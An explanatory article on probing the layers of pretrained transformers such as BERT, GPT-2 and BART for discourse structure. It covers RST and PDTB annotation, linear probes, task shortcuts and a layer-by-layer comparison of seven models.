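# Where Pretrained Transformers Encode Discourse Structure: Layer-by-Layer Probing

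## Discourse structure, transformer layers and probes

Discourse structure is the way the clauses and sentences of a text connect. For example, one may give the cause of another, concede a point against it, or add detail to it. Linguists record these connections as labels on stretches of text. Since about 2020, researchers have used the labels to examine transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every word. For each layer, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers and test how well it predicts the linguists' labels. The layer with the best score may be where the model encodes discourse structure, though the result depends on the task, the model and the design of the probe.

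### The structure of a short passage

Two invented sentences are enough to show what the labels look like:

> The basement of the library flooded because a pipe had burst. Although the water reached the shelves, the oldest maps survived.

An analyst starts by cutting the passage into elementary discourse units (EDUs), the smallest segments in a discourse analysis. An EDU is usually a clause, and here there are four:

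1. The basement of the library flooded
2. because a pipe had burst.
3. Although the water reached the shelves,
4. the oldest maps survived.

A discourse relation is the link in meaning between two stretches of text. Connectives are words that signal such a relation, such as "because" and "although". A relation signaled by a connective is explicit. If there is no connective and the reader has to infer the relation, as with the first two sentences of this paragraph, it is implicit.

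It is not always obvious how to divide a text into EDUs. In *Discourse Tagging Reference Manual*, Carlson and Marcu give the same news about Xerox's quarterly income in four wordings, from two full sentences down to a single clause. Although the meaning barely changes, the first three wordings contain two EDUs each and the last contains one. Their rules for identifying EDUs rely on grammar. A clause that acts as the subject or object of a verb does not normally count as an EDU, but a clause that reports what somebody said or thought usually does, so "The company says it will shut down its plant" is split after "says". A probe that finds EDU boundaries may therefore be detecting mostly clause boundaries, which are part of syntax.

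Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) builds the units into a tree. According to the RST site's *Introduction to RST*, William Mann, Sandra Thompson and Christian Matthiessen noticed in about 1983 that no theory of text structure was detailed enough to guide a program that writes, and RST grew out of that gap. Neighbouring units join into a span, neighbouring spans join into a longer one, and so on until a single tree covers the document. Each join has a relation and a nuclearity. Nuclearity means which part is central (the nucleus) and which part supports it (the satellite). For the library passage, the tree looks like this:

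- Whole passage: elaboration
  - Nucleus: the first sentence, itself a cause relation
    - Nucleus: unit 1, the flood
    - Satellite: unit 2, the burst pipe
  - Satellite: the second sentence, itself a concession
    - Satellite: unit 3, the water at the shelves
    - Nucleus: unit 4, the surviving maps

The flood is a nucleus because the passage is about the flood, and the pipe is mentioned only to explain it. In a concession, the author affirms both situations, and the satellite is the one that seems inconsistent with the nucleus. The elaboration at the top is the least certain of the three labels. Another analyst could call the second sentence a contrast with the first, and according to the RST site, a text may have more than one analysis.

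Carlson and Marcu offer a deletion test for nuclearity. Deleting both satellites from their example leaves "The basement of the library flooded. The oldest maps survived.", which still works, though a bit weakly. Deleting the nuclei (units 1 and 4) instead leaves "because a pipe had burst. Although the water reached the shelves", which is much less coherent. Wording also affects nuclearity, sometimes more than content does. In an example about a fall in Salomon's stock, they treat an "although" clause as a satellite. When two sentences linked by "nevertheless" give almost the same facts, they treat both as nuclei, in what RST calls a multinuclear relation. A probe could therefore predict nuclearity correctly in many cases from a handful of such words.

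That manual belongs to the RST Discourse Treebank, which supplies English labels for several probing studies. Carlson, Marcu and Okurowski, in *Building a Discourse-Tagged Corpus in the Framework of Rhetorical Structure Theory*, describe 385 documents and 78 relations in 16 classes. Their annotators agreed less on harder decisions. In the last round, on five documents, three annotators reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.97 on EDUs, 0.90 on spans, 0.86 on nuclearity and 0.76 on relations. The relation labels therefore contain some noise, and a relation probe's imperfect score does not necessarily mean that the probe has failed to detect something. The same relation name can also be defined differently. On the RST site's list the satellite of a cause relation states the cause, while in the treebank the nucleus does.

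The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) does without the tree. Its annotators also worked on Wall Street Journal text, but they labelled relations between pairs of spans and never assembled them into a whole. Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues (2007), in *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual*, call the span that goes with the connective Arg2 and the other span Arg1. Units 1 and 2 of the library passage become:

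- Connective: because (explicit)
- Arg1: The basement of the library flooded
- Arg2: a pipe had burst
- Sense: CONTINGENCY:Cause:reason

The sense is written from general to specific. Contingency is one of four classes, along with temporal, comparison and expansion. Cause is a type of contingency. "Reason" means that Arg2 is the cause and Arg1 the effect, but neither span is a nucleus.

When two adjacent sentences in a paragraph had no connective between them, the annotators inserted one to express the relation they inferred, which for the library passage might be "however". PDTB 2.0 contains 18,459 explicit connectives and 16,053 implicit ones, so studying only the explicit ones leaves out a large share of the relations. In another 5,210 cases, Prasad and colleagues record no discourse relation, only that the second sentence says more about a person or thing in the first.

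Even an explicit connective does not always signal a single discourse relation. In the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Sample annotation of explicit relations*, one "since" expresses both time and reason.

### What a transformer layer does

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a starting vector that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. Each layer then takes in one vector per token and outputs a new vector for each, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The base version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers.

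Inside a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For token $i$, a head computes a weight for every token $j$ that $i$ may draw on:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are short vectors that the head derives from the current vectors of the two tokens, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The weights for one token sum to 1. The head derives a third vector from each token and averages these vectors using the weights $a_{ij}$. The layer combines the averages from all its heads, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the output of each of these two steps to the token's existing vector, with some rescaling, instead of overwriting it.

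For discourse, a transformer layer matters mainly because it moves information between tokens. The starting vector of "because" contains nothing about the clauses it connects. A token's hidden state can encode the relation between two clauses only after some layer has carried information across the clause boundary. Since each layer adds to what it receives, there is no reason to expect a sharp line between layers that encode a relation and layers that do not.

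### Three architectures and six training objectives

In encoder-only models, each token can attend to the whole input. These models include BERT, RoBERTa (the same design as BERT, trained on about ten times as much text), ALBERT (a much smaller variant) and ELECTRA. In decoder-only models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

In the library passage, BERT's hidden state for "flooded" can contain information about the pipe. GPT-2's cannot at any layer, because the pipe is mentioned later, so only the tokens from "because" onwards can relate the two clauses. *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2020) suggested that this limitation is one reason why GPT-2 encodes less rhetorical information than BERT.

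BART and T5 are encoder-decoder models. The encoder works like BERT. A token in the decoder draws on earlier decoder tokens and, through a second set of attention heads, on the encoder's final output. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) treats BART and T5 as having six encoder layers and six decoder layers each, and numbers the decoder layers 7 to 12. This numbering can mislead because the decoder starts from its own token vectors, so layer 7 of BART does not continue layer 6 the way layer 7 of BERT does.

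None of these models learned from discourse labels. They learned from raw text, through one or two exercises each:

- Masked-word prediction (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT): the training procedure hides some tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides.
- Next-sentence prediction (BERT): the model receives two segments and decides whether the second really followed the first in the source.
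- Sentence-order prediction (ALBERT): the model receives two consecutive segments and decides whether they are in their original order or swapped.
- Replaced-token detection (ELECTRA): a smaller network, which learns by masked-word prediction, slips in plausible substitutes, and the main model marks each token as original or replaced.
- Next-word prediction (GPT-2): the model predicts each token from the tokens before it.
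- Denoising (BART, T5): the encoder receives a damaged text, and the decoder writes out the original or the missing pieces.

Next-sentence prediction and sentence-order prediction look like small discourse tasks, though topic alone is usually enough to identify a segment from another document. BERT and ALBERT place a special token at the front of the input and, in training, use its final hidden state to make the prediction about the two segments. This is why probing studies often use that token's hidden state, called the [CLS] vector, to represent the whole input.

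### How to probe a layer

Koto and colleagues followed a procedure that most layer-by-layer studies share. With nuclearity as the label, it goes like this:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run a text through it, for example units 3 and 4 of the library passage.
3. Take the hidden states of layer $l$, one vector per token.
4. Pool them into a vector of fixed length.
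5. Train a probe to predict the label (here, satellite then nucleus) from that vector, over many labelled pairs.
6. Score the probe on held-out pairs, which played no part in its training.
7. Return to step 3 with the next layer and a new probe.

For English nuclearity, Koto and colleagues had 16,903 pairs for training, 1,943 for deciding when to stop and 2,308 for the final score.

Pooling turns many token vectors into one. A probe of this kind needs it because clauses differ in length and the probe's input cannot. The simplest method is to average the $n$ token vectors of a clause:

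$$x^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. The alternative is to keep the [CLS] vector and ignore the rest. Koto and colleagues used the [CLS] vector for BERT and ALBERT when they classified pairs of texts. For the other models they averaged each text separately and laid the two averages end to end. The choice affects the scores. Some tasks need no pooling at all: to find EDU boundaries, the probe labels every token as boundary or not.

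The probe itself can be very small. A linear probe multiplies the pooled vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each label, and turns the results into probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W x^{(l)} + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable. A probe with one hidden layer puts a nonlinear step in between:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x^{(l)} + b_1) + b_2)$$

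where $\sigma$ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a vector of 768 numbers and 18 relation labels, the linear probe has 13,842 adjustable numbers. With a hidden layer of 100 units, it has 78,718. BERT itself has about 110 million.

Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use, a dispute Belinkov reviews in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Some prefer linear probes because a larger probe may work out the answer by itself, in which case its score is weak evidence about the model. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should instead use the most powerful probe available if they want to know how much information a representation contains. For comparing layers, linear probes seem the better choice. A probe powerful enough to be a discourse parser could do well on almost any layer, or even on the bare words, so its scores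 would differ little between layers. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of a probe in a way that fits this use, as measuring how easy a property is to decode.

### Where the method came from

Layer-by-layer probing started with images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes on successive blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to identify the object in each picture. The probes' error fell from 0.94 at the first block probed to 0.31 at the last, and almost never rose from one block to the next.

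Discourse probes need not show the same curve. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same classes that ResNet-50 had learned to output, so it makes sense that the later layers did best. A language model outputs words, and its training does not require nuclearity to be easiest to decode from the top layers.

Alain and Bengio also explained why probes did better on deep layers, even though a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. They argued that depth changes the form of the information and makes it easier to use. In text, likewise, all the information available to the model about the flood and the pipe is already in the words of the passage. A "best layer" for cause relations is the layer where a small classifier can read them off most easily, which need not be the layer where the model first computes them.

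Belinkov traces language probes to two studies from 2015, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Later work on pretrained transformers concentrated on syntax within the sentence. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues wrote that nobody had analysed rhetorical knowledge between sentences, and Koto and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2021. The probing method has hardly changed since. *LPASS* (2025), a study of large language models that look for security flaws in code, describes a linear probe after each layer that predicts a property as simple as the number of lines in a program.

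### What a high score shows

A high score on held-out text shows that a classifier can decode the label from that layer, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately. The model produces its vectors once, and the probe then learns from them without reference to the model's predictions. In the library passage, concession might be easy to decode at layer 8 yet have no effect on the next word GPT-2 predicts.

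Experiments support this worry. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy built training sets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's vectors. Alex Tamkin and colleagues found in 2020 that the layers with high probing scores were not always the ones that mattered for fine-tuning the whole model on the same task.

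Charles Lovering and colleagues, however, found in 2021 that the easier a property was to extract, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it. This is also a correlation, and probing scores alone cannot show causation. To test for causation, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see whether the model's output changes.

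## Classifier probes on seven tasks: how the best layer changes with the task

Koto and colleagues probed seven models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, GPT-2, BART and T5) on seven discourse tasks. They trained a separate small probe on the frozen hidden states for each combination of model, task and layer. With 12 layers per model and three runs per combination, that makes 1,764 probes for English alone. The results show how the best layer in a given model changes with the task.

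### The seven tasks

| Task | Input | What the probe predicts | English data (training / development / test) | Labels | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | 2, 4, 6 or 8 sentences, plus four candidates | The true next sentence | XSum news articles: 8,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 4 candidates | Accuracy |
| Sentence ordering | 3 to 7 shuffled sentences | The position of each sentence | XSum news articles: 8,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 7 positions | Rank correlation |
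| Connective | Two clauses or sentences without their connective | The missing connective | DisSent, from novels: 10,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 15 | Accuracy |
| Nuclearity | Two neighbouring spans | Which span is the nucleus, or both | RST Discourse Treebank: 16,903 / 1,943 / 2,308 | 3 | Accuracy |
| Relation | The same pairs of spans | The discourse relation | As for nuclearity | 18 | Accuracy |
| EDU segmentation | The tokens of a document | Boundary or no boundary, for each token | RST Discourse Treebank: 312 / 35 / 38 documents | 2 | F1 |
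| Story ending | A four-sentence story, plus two endings | The right ending | Story Cloze Test, version 1: 1,683 / 188 / 1,871 | 2 endings | Accuracy |

Nuclearity and relation pairs come from every level of the tree. The library passage would supply three pairs: units 1 and 2, units 3 and 4, and the two whole sentences. A span can therefore be a clause or several paragraphs, although the probe receives at most 250 tokens of each span. The treebank supplies the spans, so the probe doesn't have to find them. Two of the 18 relation labels don't describe relations in meaning. "Same unit" rejoins the halves of a clause that another clause interrupts, and "textual organization" connects parts of the layout, such as a title and the text below it.

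Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2017) collected the connective data for *DisSent* by searching unpublished novels for 15 common connectives. A grammatical parser found the two clauses that each connective links. For example, "Because it was cold outside, I wore a jacket" becomes the pair "I wore a jacket" and "it was cold outside", with "because" as the label. This gave 4.7 million pairs without human annotation. Koto and colleagues used 12,000 of them.

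For the next-sentence task, the probe judges each candidate separately as a continuation of the context. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25 on this task and 0.5 on story endings, and an average correlation of zero on ordering. For tasks where some labels are more common than others, always choosing the most frequent label gives an accuracy equal to that label's share of the examples, which is well above 0.5 for nuclearity.

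### From the middle of BERT to the top

The table below lists BERT's scores at its first, best and last layers, with RoBERTa's best layers for comparison. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Task | BERT, layer 1 | BERT, best layer | BERT, layer 12 | BERT layers within 0.02 of the best | RoBERTa, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDU segmentation | 0.30 | 6–7 (0.56) | 0.39 | 5–8 | 2 (0.92) |
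| Sentence ordering | 0.28 | 6 (0.35) | 0.32 | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 7 (0.39) |
| Nuclearity | 0.62 | 8 (0.81) | 0.76 | 7–11 | 5, 6, 9 (0.79) |
| Relation | 0.38 | 7–9 (0.65) | 0.59 | 7–11 | 6–10 (0.61) |
| Connective | 0.28 | 9, 11 (0.59) | 0.56 | 7–11 | 8–10 (0.54) |
| Story ending | 0.58 | 11–12 (0.76) | 0.76 | 10–12 | 8–10 (0.86) |
| Next sentence | 0.36 | 12 (0.99) | 0.99 | 5, 6, 10–12 | 5–7 (0.96) |

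The data are not precise enough to order the tasks by their best layers (6 for boundaries, 8 for nuclearity, 9 for connectives and 11 for story endings). For these two models, the standard deviation over the three runs was as high as 0.02 for some scores, so a difference of 0.01 between layers may be due to chance. If we count every layer within 0.02 of the best, nuclearity, relations and connectives all have the same range in BERT, layers 7 to 11. Koto and colleagues also noticed that the curves for these three tasks are similar, and found this interesting because the connective data come from a different corpus and are not based on RST.

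The tasks still follow a rough order across layers. In BERT, segmentation scores peak in the middle layers and then fall by about 30% by the top layer. Scores on the three relation tasks level off slightly later and decline a little at the end. The score on story endings is still at its highest in the top layer. RoBERTa shows the same rough order, but its segmentation score peaks much earlier, at layer 2.

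The next-sentence task fits the pattern less well. BERT already scores 0.95 on it by layer 4, so the peak at layer 12 is only a few hundredths higher. At layer 12, the probe also uses the same [CLS] vector that BERT used for next-sentence prediction in training. RoBERTa was not trained on next-sentence prediction, and its score falls from 0.96 in the middle layers to 0.90 at the top. It seems safer to attribute BERT's peak at layer 12 to its training than to the task itself.

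The coarse pattern also appears in BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Segmentation peaks there at layer 14 (0.59), nuclearity at 16 (0.83), relations at 17 and 18 (0.68), connectives at 18 to 21 (0.63) and story endings at 20 and 22 (0.84). In the Spanish version of BERT, segmentation peaks at layer 8 and relations at layer 10. In the German version, the peaks are barely separated, with segmentation at layer 7, nuclearity at 8, and relations at 8 and 10. Only English had a story task.

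### What the segmentation score measures

Koto and colleagues describe the segmentation metric as macro-averaged F1. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted boundaries that are real) with recall (the share of real boundaries that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-averaged F1 is normally the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, here "boundary" and "no boundary". Some of the published scores are close to impossible under that definition. If one token in ten is a boundary, a probe that always answers "no boundary" has an F1 of 0 on boundaries and about 0.95 on the other label, which averages to 0.47. Yet the published score is 0.00 for the top layer of T5, 0.11 for the top layer of ALBERT and 0.10 for the first decoder layer of BART. To average zero across both labels, a probe would have to get practically every token wrong, in which case reversing its answers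 would make it excellent.

The published figure is most likely F1 on boundaries alone. The word "macro" may refer to averaging over documents, though this is a guess. If the figure is boundary F1, BERT's 0.56 would be roughly 0.75 on the two-label average, and it would not be comparable with the 0.81 for nuclearity, which is an accuracy. The shape of the curve across layers is still informative, but when boundaries are rare, an uncertain probe tends to predict "no boundary", and boundary F1 drops sharply. A zero for T5 therefore shows that the probe stopped predicting boundaries correctly, but the hidden states may still contain some information about them.

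### Local cues, combined spans and inference

The obvious explanation is that the tasks need different amounts of processing. An EDU boundary usually has cues within a few tokens, such as a comma, a full stop or a word like "because", and a couple of layers can combine them. A relation depends on two spans. "A pipe had burst" is a cause only in combination with the flood, so the model must process each clause before combining the two. Story endings also require inference. In one story from the test, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him. The incoherent ending is "John was happy about being rejected." Every word of it fits the story, so ruling it out requires knowledge of how people react to rejection.

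In an influential paper, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed BERT's layers for the steps of a traditional language-processing system and found them in the traditional order: parts of speech, parsing, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). One might expect discourse relations to come after all of these. Wietse de Vries, Andreas van Cranenburgh and Malvina Nissim reported roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020). But when they looked more closely at parts of speech, they found that the idea of a neatly ordered pipeline was too simple.

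Koto and colleagues measured the layer scores and found similar-looking curves in a larger BERT and in other languages. They did not test the explanation, since they did not vary how local the cues were or how much inference an item needed while keeping the rest of the task the same. Their remark that the models capture "high-level story understanding" in deeper layers is an interpretation of one rising curve.

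There is also a rival explanation, which is that some tasks simply involve longer stretches of text. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, went back to the pipeline result with this in mind. They used the same measure as Tenney and colleagues, which isn't the best layer but an average called the expected layer. A probe receives all the layers up to $l$, and $\Delta^{(l)}$ is the improvement in its score when layer $l$ joins the others:

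$$E_{\text{layer}} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{12} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{12} \Delta^{(l)}}$$

Slobodkin and colleagues then sorted the examples by context length, the smallest number of tokens that a prediction requires. For tasks such as coreference, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. Parsing had a lower expected layer than recognizing names at any given context length, but a higher one when all the parsing examples spanned nine or more tokens and all the names spanned three to five. By changing the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of the same seven tasks in the same model.

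Nobody matched the discourse tasks for input length, which is a serious problem for any ranking of them. A probe may need only a few tokens to detect a boundary, but two spans to classify a relation and five sentences to judge a story ending. Tasks that depend on more distant context also have longer inputs, so the published scores cannot fully separate the effect of distance from the effect of length.

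The clauses from novels in the connective task have at most 50 words each, while a treebank span may contribute up to 250 tokens, yet both kinds of pair do best in the same BERT layers. The extra length doesn't seem to have moved the treebank peak to a higher layer, though this is weak evidence because many treebank pairs are short too. The next-sentence task is stronger evidence, because its inputs are among the longest, with up to eight sentences of context, yet BERT nearly solves it by layer 4. A task with long input evidently doesn't need the upper layers if a short cue is enough to answer it.

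It would be easy to test this directly by sorting the nuclearity and relation pairs by length, finding the best layer for each length, and checking whether that layer changes. The treebank has more than 21,000 such pairs.

### Shortcuts in the tasks

A probe may also score well through a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label without information about how the text connects. The best layer then depends partly on where that cue is easiest to detect. All seven tasks are somewhat vulnerable to this.

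The story endings are the worst case, and the shortcut there has been measured. The test writers saw four sentences and added one right ending and one wrong one. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that the two assignments produce different styles. Wrong endings are slightly shorter on average (8.47 words against 8.75), use fewer pronouns and contain more negative words such as "hates". A simple linear classifier given only the endings chose the right one 72.4% of the time.

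Schwartz and colleagues trained on endings from 1,683 stories and tested on endings from 1,871. The probing study used the same numbers from the same dataset, so the comparison is unusually fair. BERT scores 0.72 or 0.73 from layer 6 to layer 9 and peaks at 0.76. The rise from 0.58 to 0.72 could come entirely from better detection of style, and only the last few hundredths exceed what a classifier can do without the story. RoBERTa scores 0.72 at layer 1 and reaches 0.86, which leaves more room for use of the context, though better detection of style might also explain some of that gain. Koto and colleagues knew about the bias, but they needed to score dozens of layers and the answers to the improved second version of the test were not public, so they used the first version. They did not report results for a probe given only the endings at each layer, which would have shown how much of each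 curve is due to style.

In the next-sentence task, a model can choose the right answer by topic alone. One context describes a cruise ship that capsized in Hubei with 456 people on board. The true continuation is about a search for eight missing people, while the three distractors concern satellite signals, opposition candidates and a bombing. Only one candidate fits a story about a shipwreck, so the model doesn't need to know anything about discourse relations. Koto and colleagues concluded from the high scores that the task is simple, and it probably is. Distractors from later in the same article would make it a much better test, because matching the topic would no longer be enough.

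The connective task looks more demanding, as Nie and colleagues intended. They point out that "She's late to class" and "she missed the bus" call for "because", while "She's sick at home" and "she missed the class" call for "so", although the wording is similar. Still, a classifier that only counted short word sequences, trained on over four million pairs, got 51.8% of their full 15-connective set right. BERT reached 77.5% when all its weights were fine-tuned. Frozen BERT does worse than that classifier in layers 1 to 5 and peaks at 0.59, though with only 10,000 training examples. Humans can't score perfectly either, because several connectives often fit. In Nie and colleagues' example, "Bob saw Alice was at the party" can be joined to "he went home" with "then", "so" or "but".

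Some of the cues sit inside a single clause. The one English example that Koto and colleagues print pairs "Two men nudged the door open" with "Slipped into the room with him". The second part has no subject, which practically rules out "because" and "although" and leaves "and" as the natural choice, however the two events are related. Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of cue in *Mining Discourse Markers for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning*. They gave a simple word-based classifier pairs of sentences from the web and asked it to choose among some 200 candidate connectives. It was right 21.9% of the time, against 1.2% for always guessing the most common one. When they replaced each second sentence with a random one that had followed the same connective elsewhere, accuracy rose to 24.8%, even though the two sentences were now unrelated. The classifier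 had been using cues from each sentence separately. Sileo and colleagues used different data and a much simpler model, so the figures don't carry over to BERT, but the same shuffle would work on the hidden states of any layer.

For nuclearity and relations, the obvious cue is a connective such as "although", which the treebank leaves in the text. Attribution, which links a reporting clause such as "the company says" to what the company said, has a different cue. A probe can recognize most attribution pairs from the verb of saying, and Koto and colleagues count 3,041 of them among the 21,154 pairs. Elaboration is the most common label, with 7,830 pairs, and probably the vaguest, so a probe can also do fairly well by choosing it when it finds no other cue. The study reports no scores by relation, so we can't tell whether the peak around layer 8 comes from cause and contrast or mostly from attribution.

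EDU boundaries often coincide with punctuation. The library passage has three internal boundaries: one follows a full stop, one follows a comma, and the third comes just before "because". A rule that marked a boundary in each of these places would find all three, but it would also make mistakes, since most commas in a list are not boundaries and newspaper clauses often begin without punctuation or a connective. RoBERTa's jump from 0.68 at layer 1 to 0.92 at layer 2 fits the idea that a token and its close neighbours contain most of what the probe needs. BERT should have the same cues, apart from capital letters, which the version in the study removes, but it never scores above 0.56. So punctuation may help explain why the task is easy for RoBERTa, but other factors must matter too. Koto and colleagues give no score for a punctuation rule, which would have been a useful baseline.

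### Why sentence ordering stays near 0.4

Ordering is the one task on which every English model does poorly. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the original order, −1 for the exact reverse and 0 on average for a random order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and true positions of sentence $i$, and there are $n$ sentences, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

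The highest score from any layer of an English model is 0.43, from ELECTRA. BERT models for other languages score higher, with bests of 0.45 in Chinese, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.65 in German, but those scores are on Wikipedia articles instead of news. Scores fall as the number of sentences rises from three to seven, which Koto and colleagues took as a sign that the models are bad at discourse over several sentences.

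The probe's design is plausibly part of the reason. The method comes from *IndoLEM and IndoBERT* (2020), an Indonesian benchmark that Koto, Lau and Baldwin also worked on. The probe takes the averaged vector of one sentence and estimates how likely that sentence is to come first, second, third and so on. A search through the possible orders (5,040 for seven sentences) then picks the highest-scoring one. The probe never compares two sentences, so any information about their order must already be in each sentence's vector, in a form that a small classifier can use.

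A single sentence mostly shows whether it could open the text. An example in the study has three sentences. One introduces David John Poole from Hereford, who poses online as a 14-year-old girl. Another begins "He says his work has led to two arrests", and the last reports that West Mercia Police do not encourage private investigations. The sentence with the full name clearly comes first, and "He says" must come somewhere after it. But the police response could come before or after the sentence about the arrests and still make an acceptable news story, even though only one of those orders counts as fully correct.

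Some arithmetic shows how far the opening sentence alone would take a probe. Suppose that it always finds the first sentence and puts the others in random order. The average correlation is then

$$E[\rho] = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,n\,(n-2)}{(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)} = \frac{3}{n+1}$$

That is 0.75 for three sentences, 0.5 for five and 0.375 for seven, or 0.53 on average over the five lengths in the data. This imaginary probe uses no information about how the later sentences connect, yet it beats every layer of every English model in the study. Its score also drops with length, as the real probes' scores do, so the drop is not good evidence about longer-range discourse. Koto and colleagues did not check which positions their probes got right, so the English probes may or may not behave like this one. If they do, BERT's shallow peak at layer 6 would reflect how well the probe identifies the first sentence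 of a news article more than how well it captures the article's structure. The German and Spanish probes must also get something right about the later sentences, since their best scores are above 0.53.

Detecting that sentences have been shuffled is much easier than restoring their order. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained all of RoBERTa to tell original texts from shuffled ones, with 97.8% accuracy. They doubted that this result had much to do with coherence. When they tested models without such training and shuffled larger blocks of sentences, which keeps more neighbouring sentences together, accuracy fell from 94% to 78%, while human readers stayed at around 95%. The models seem to have relied heavily on the links between adjacent sentences, and a probe that judges sentences one at a time makes poor use of those links.

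A correlation of 1 is also an unrealistic target. In *IndoLEM and IndoBERT*, human readers ordering threads of three to five Indonesian tweets reached a correlation of only 0.61 with the original order, and a BERT model with all its weights adjusted for the task reached 0.59. People might do better on news articles, which are more orderly than tweets, but the probing study didn't measure human performance.

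## The same probes on seven models: how the best layer changes with architecture and training

The best layer for a given task also depends on the model. BERT, ELECTRA and ALBERT each have 12 layers, but for discourse relations BERT does best at layers 7 to 9, ELECTRA at layer 11 and ALBERT at layer 12. BART reaches its highest score twice, near the top of its encoder and in the middle of its decoder. The labels and the type of probe were the same for all seven models, so these differences must come from the models or from the vectors the probes received.

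### Seven models on one scale

Scores from different tasks aren't comparable as they stand. An accuracy of 0.80 is about as good as any model gets on nuclearity, but it is poor for choosing the next sentence. Koto and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores. For each task they took all 84 of them, one for each layer of each model, and set the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

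They then averaged the seven rescaled scores at each layer. As an example of the rescaling, the lowest score on relations is 0.38 (BERT's layer 1) and the highest is 0.65 (BERT's layers 7 to 9), so a score of 0.62 becomes (0.62 − 0.38)/(0.65 − 0.38), or 0.89.

Koto and colleagues published these averages only as a graph, so the averages in the following table are recalculated from their task scores, which they rounded to two decimals. The column of best layers by average lists every layer within 0.02 of the highest average. Decoder layers are numbered 7 to 12.

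| Model | Training text | Relation, best layers | Nuclearity, best layers | Average of seven tasks, best layers | Average at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 7–9 (0.65) | 8 (0.81) | 7–10 (0.81) | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 6–10 (0.61) | 5, 6, 9 (0.79) | 7–10 (0.88) | 0.72 |
| ALBERT | 16 GB | 12 (0.63) | 12 (0.79) | 12 (0.66) | 0.66 |
| ELECTRA | 16 GB | 11 (0.64) | 8–11 (0.80) | 10–11 (0.91) | 0.86 |
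| GPT-2 | 40 GB | 7 (0.60) | 6, 8 (0.77) | 6–9 (0.71) | 0.57 |
| BART, encoder | 160 GB | 5–6 (0.62) | 6 (0.80) | 5–6 (0.85) | 0.83 |
| BART, decoder | 160 GB | 9–10 (0.62) | 10 (0.80) | 9–10 (0.80) | 0.76 |
| T5, encoder | 750 GB | 6 (0.58) | 4–6 (0.76) | 4–6 (0.63) | 0.63 |
| T5, decoder | 750 GB | 9 (0.56) | 9–10 (0.75) | 8–9 (0.53) | 0.40 |

Koto and colleagues describe BERT as strongest at layers 7 to 10, which matches the recalculation. They say ELECTRA does best in its last three layers. This is roughly right, but layer 9 (0.87) scores about the same as layer 12 (0.86), and both score below layers 10 and 11.

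Their choice of RoBERTa and BART as the best models is more debatable, because the highest average at any single layer belongs to ELECTRA, which had a tenth as much training text as either. RoBERTa does lead when scores are averaged over all 12 layers, with 0.79 against 0.77 for both BART and ELECTRA. So ELECTRA is the better choice for someone who can test each layer first, and RoBERTa is safer for someone who can't.

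The best layer is also less clear in some models than in others. Across layers, the relation score stays between 0.55 and 0.60 in GPT-2 and between 0.55 and 0.61 in RoBERTa, while BERT's climbs from 0.38 to 0.65. Scores differ by up to 0.02 between runs, so almost half of GPT-2's layers could plausibly be the best one. Much of BERT's climb may be due to pooling. Koto and colleagues probed BERT and ALBERT through the [CLS] vector, and these two models start at 0.38 and 0.40, while the five models with averaged vectors start at 0.50 to 0.55.

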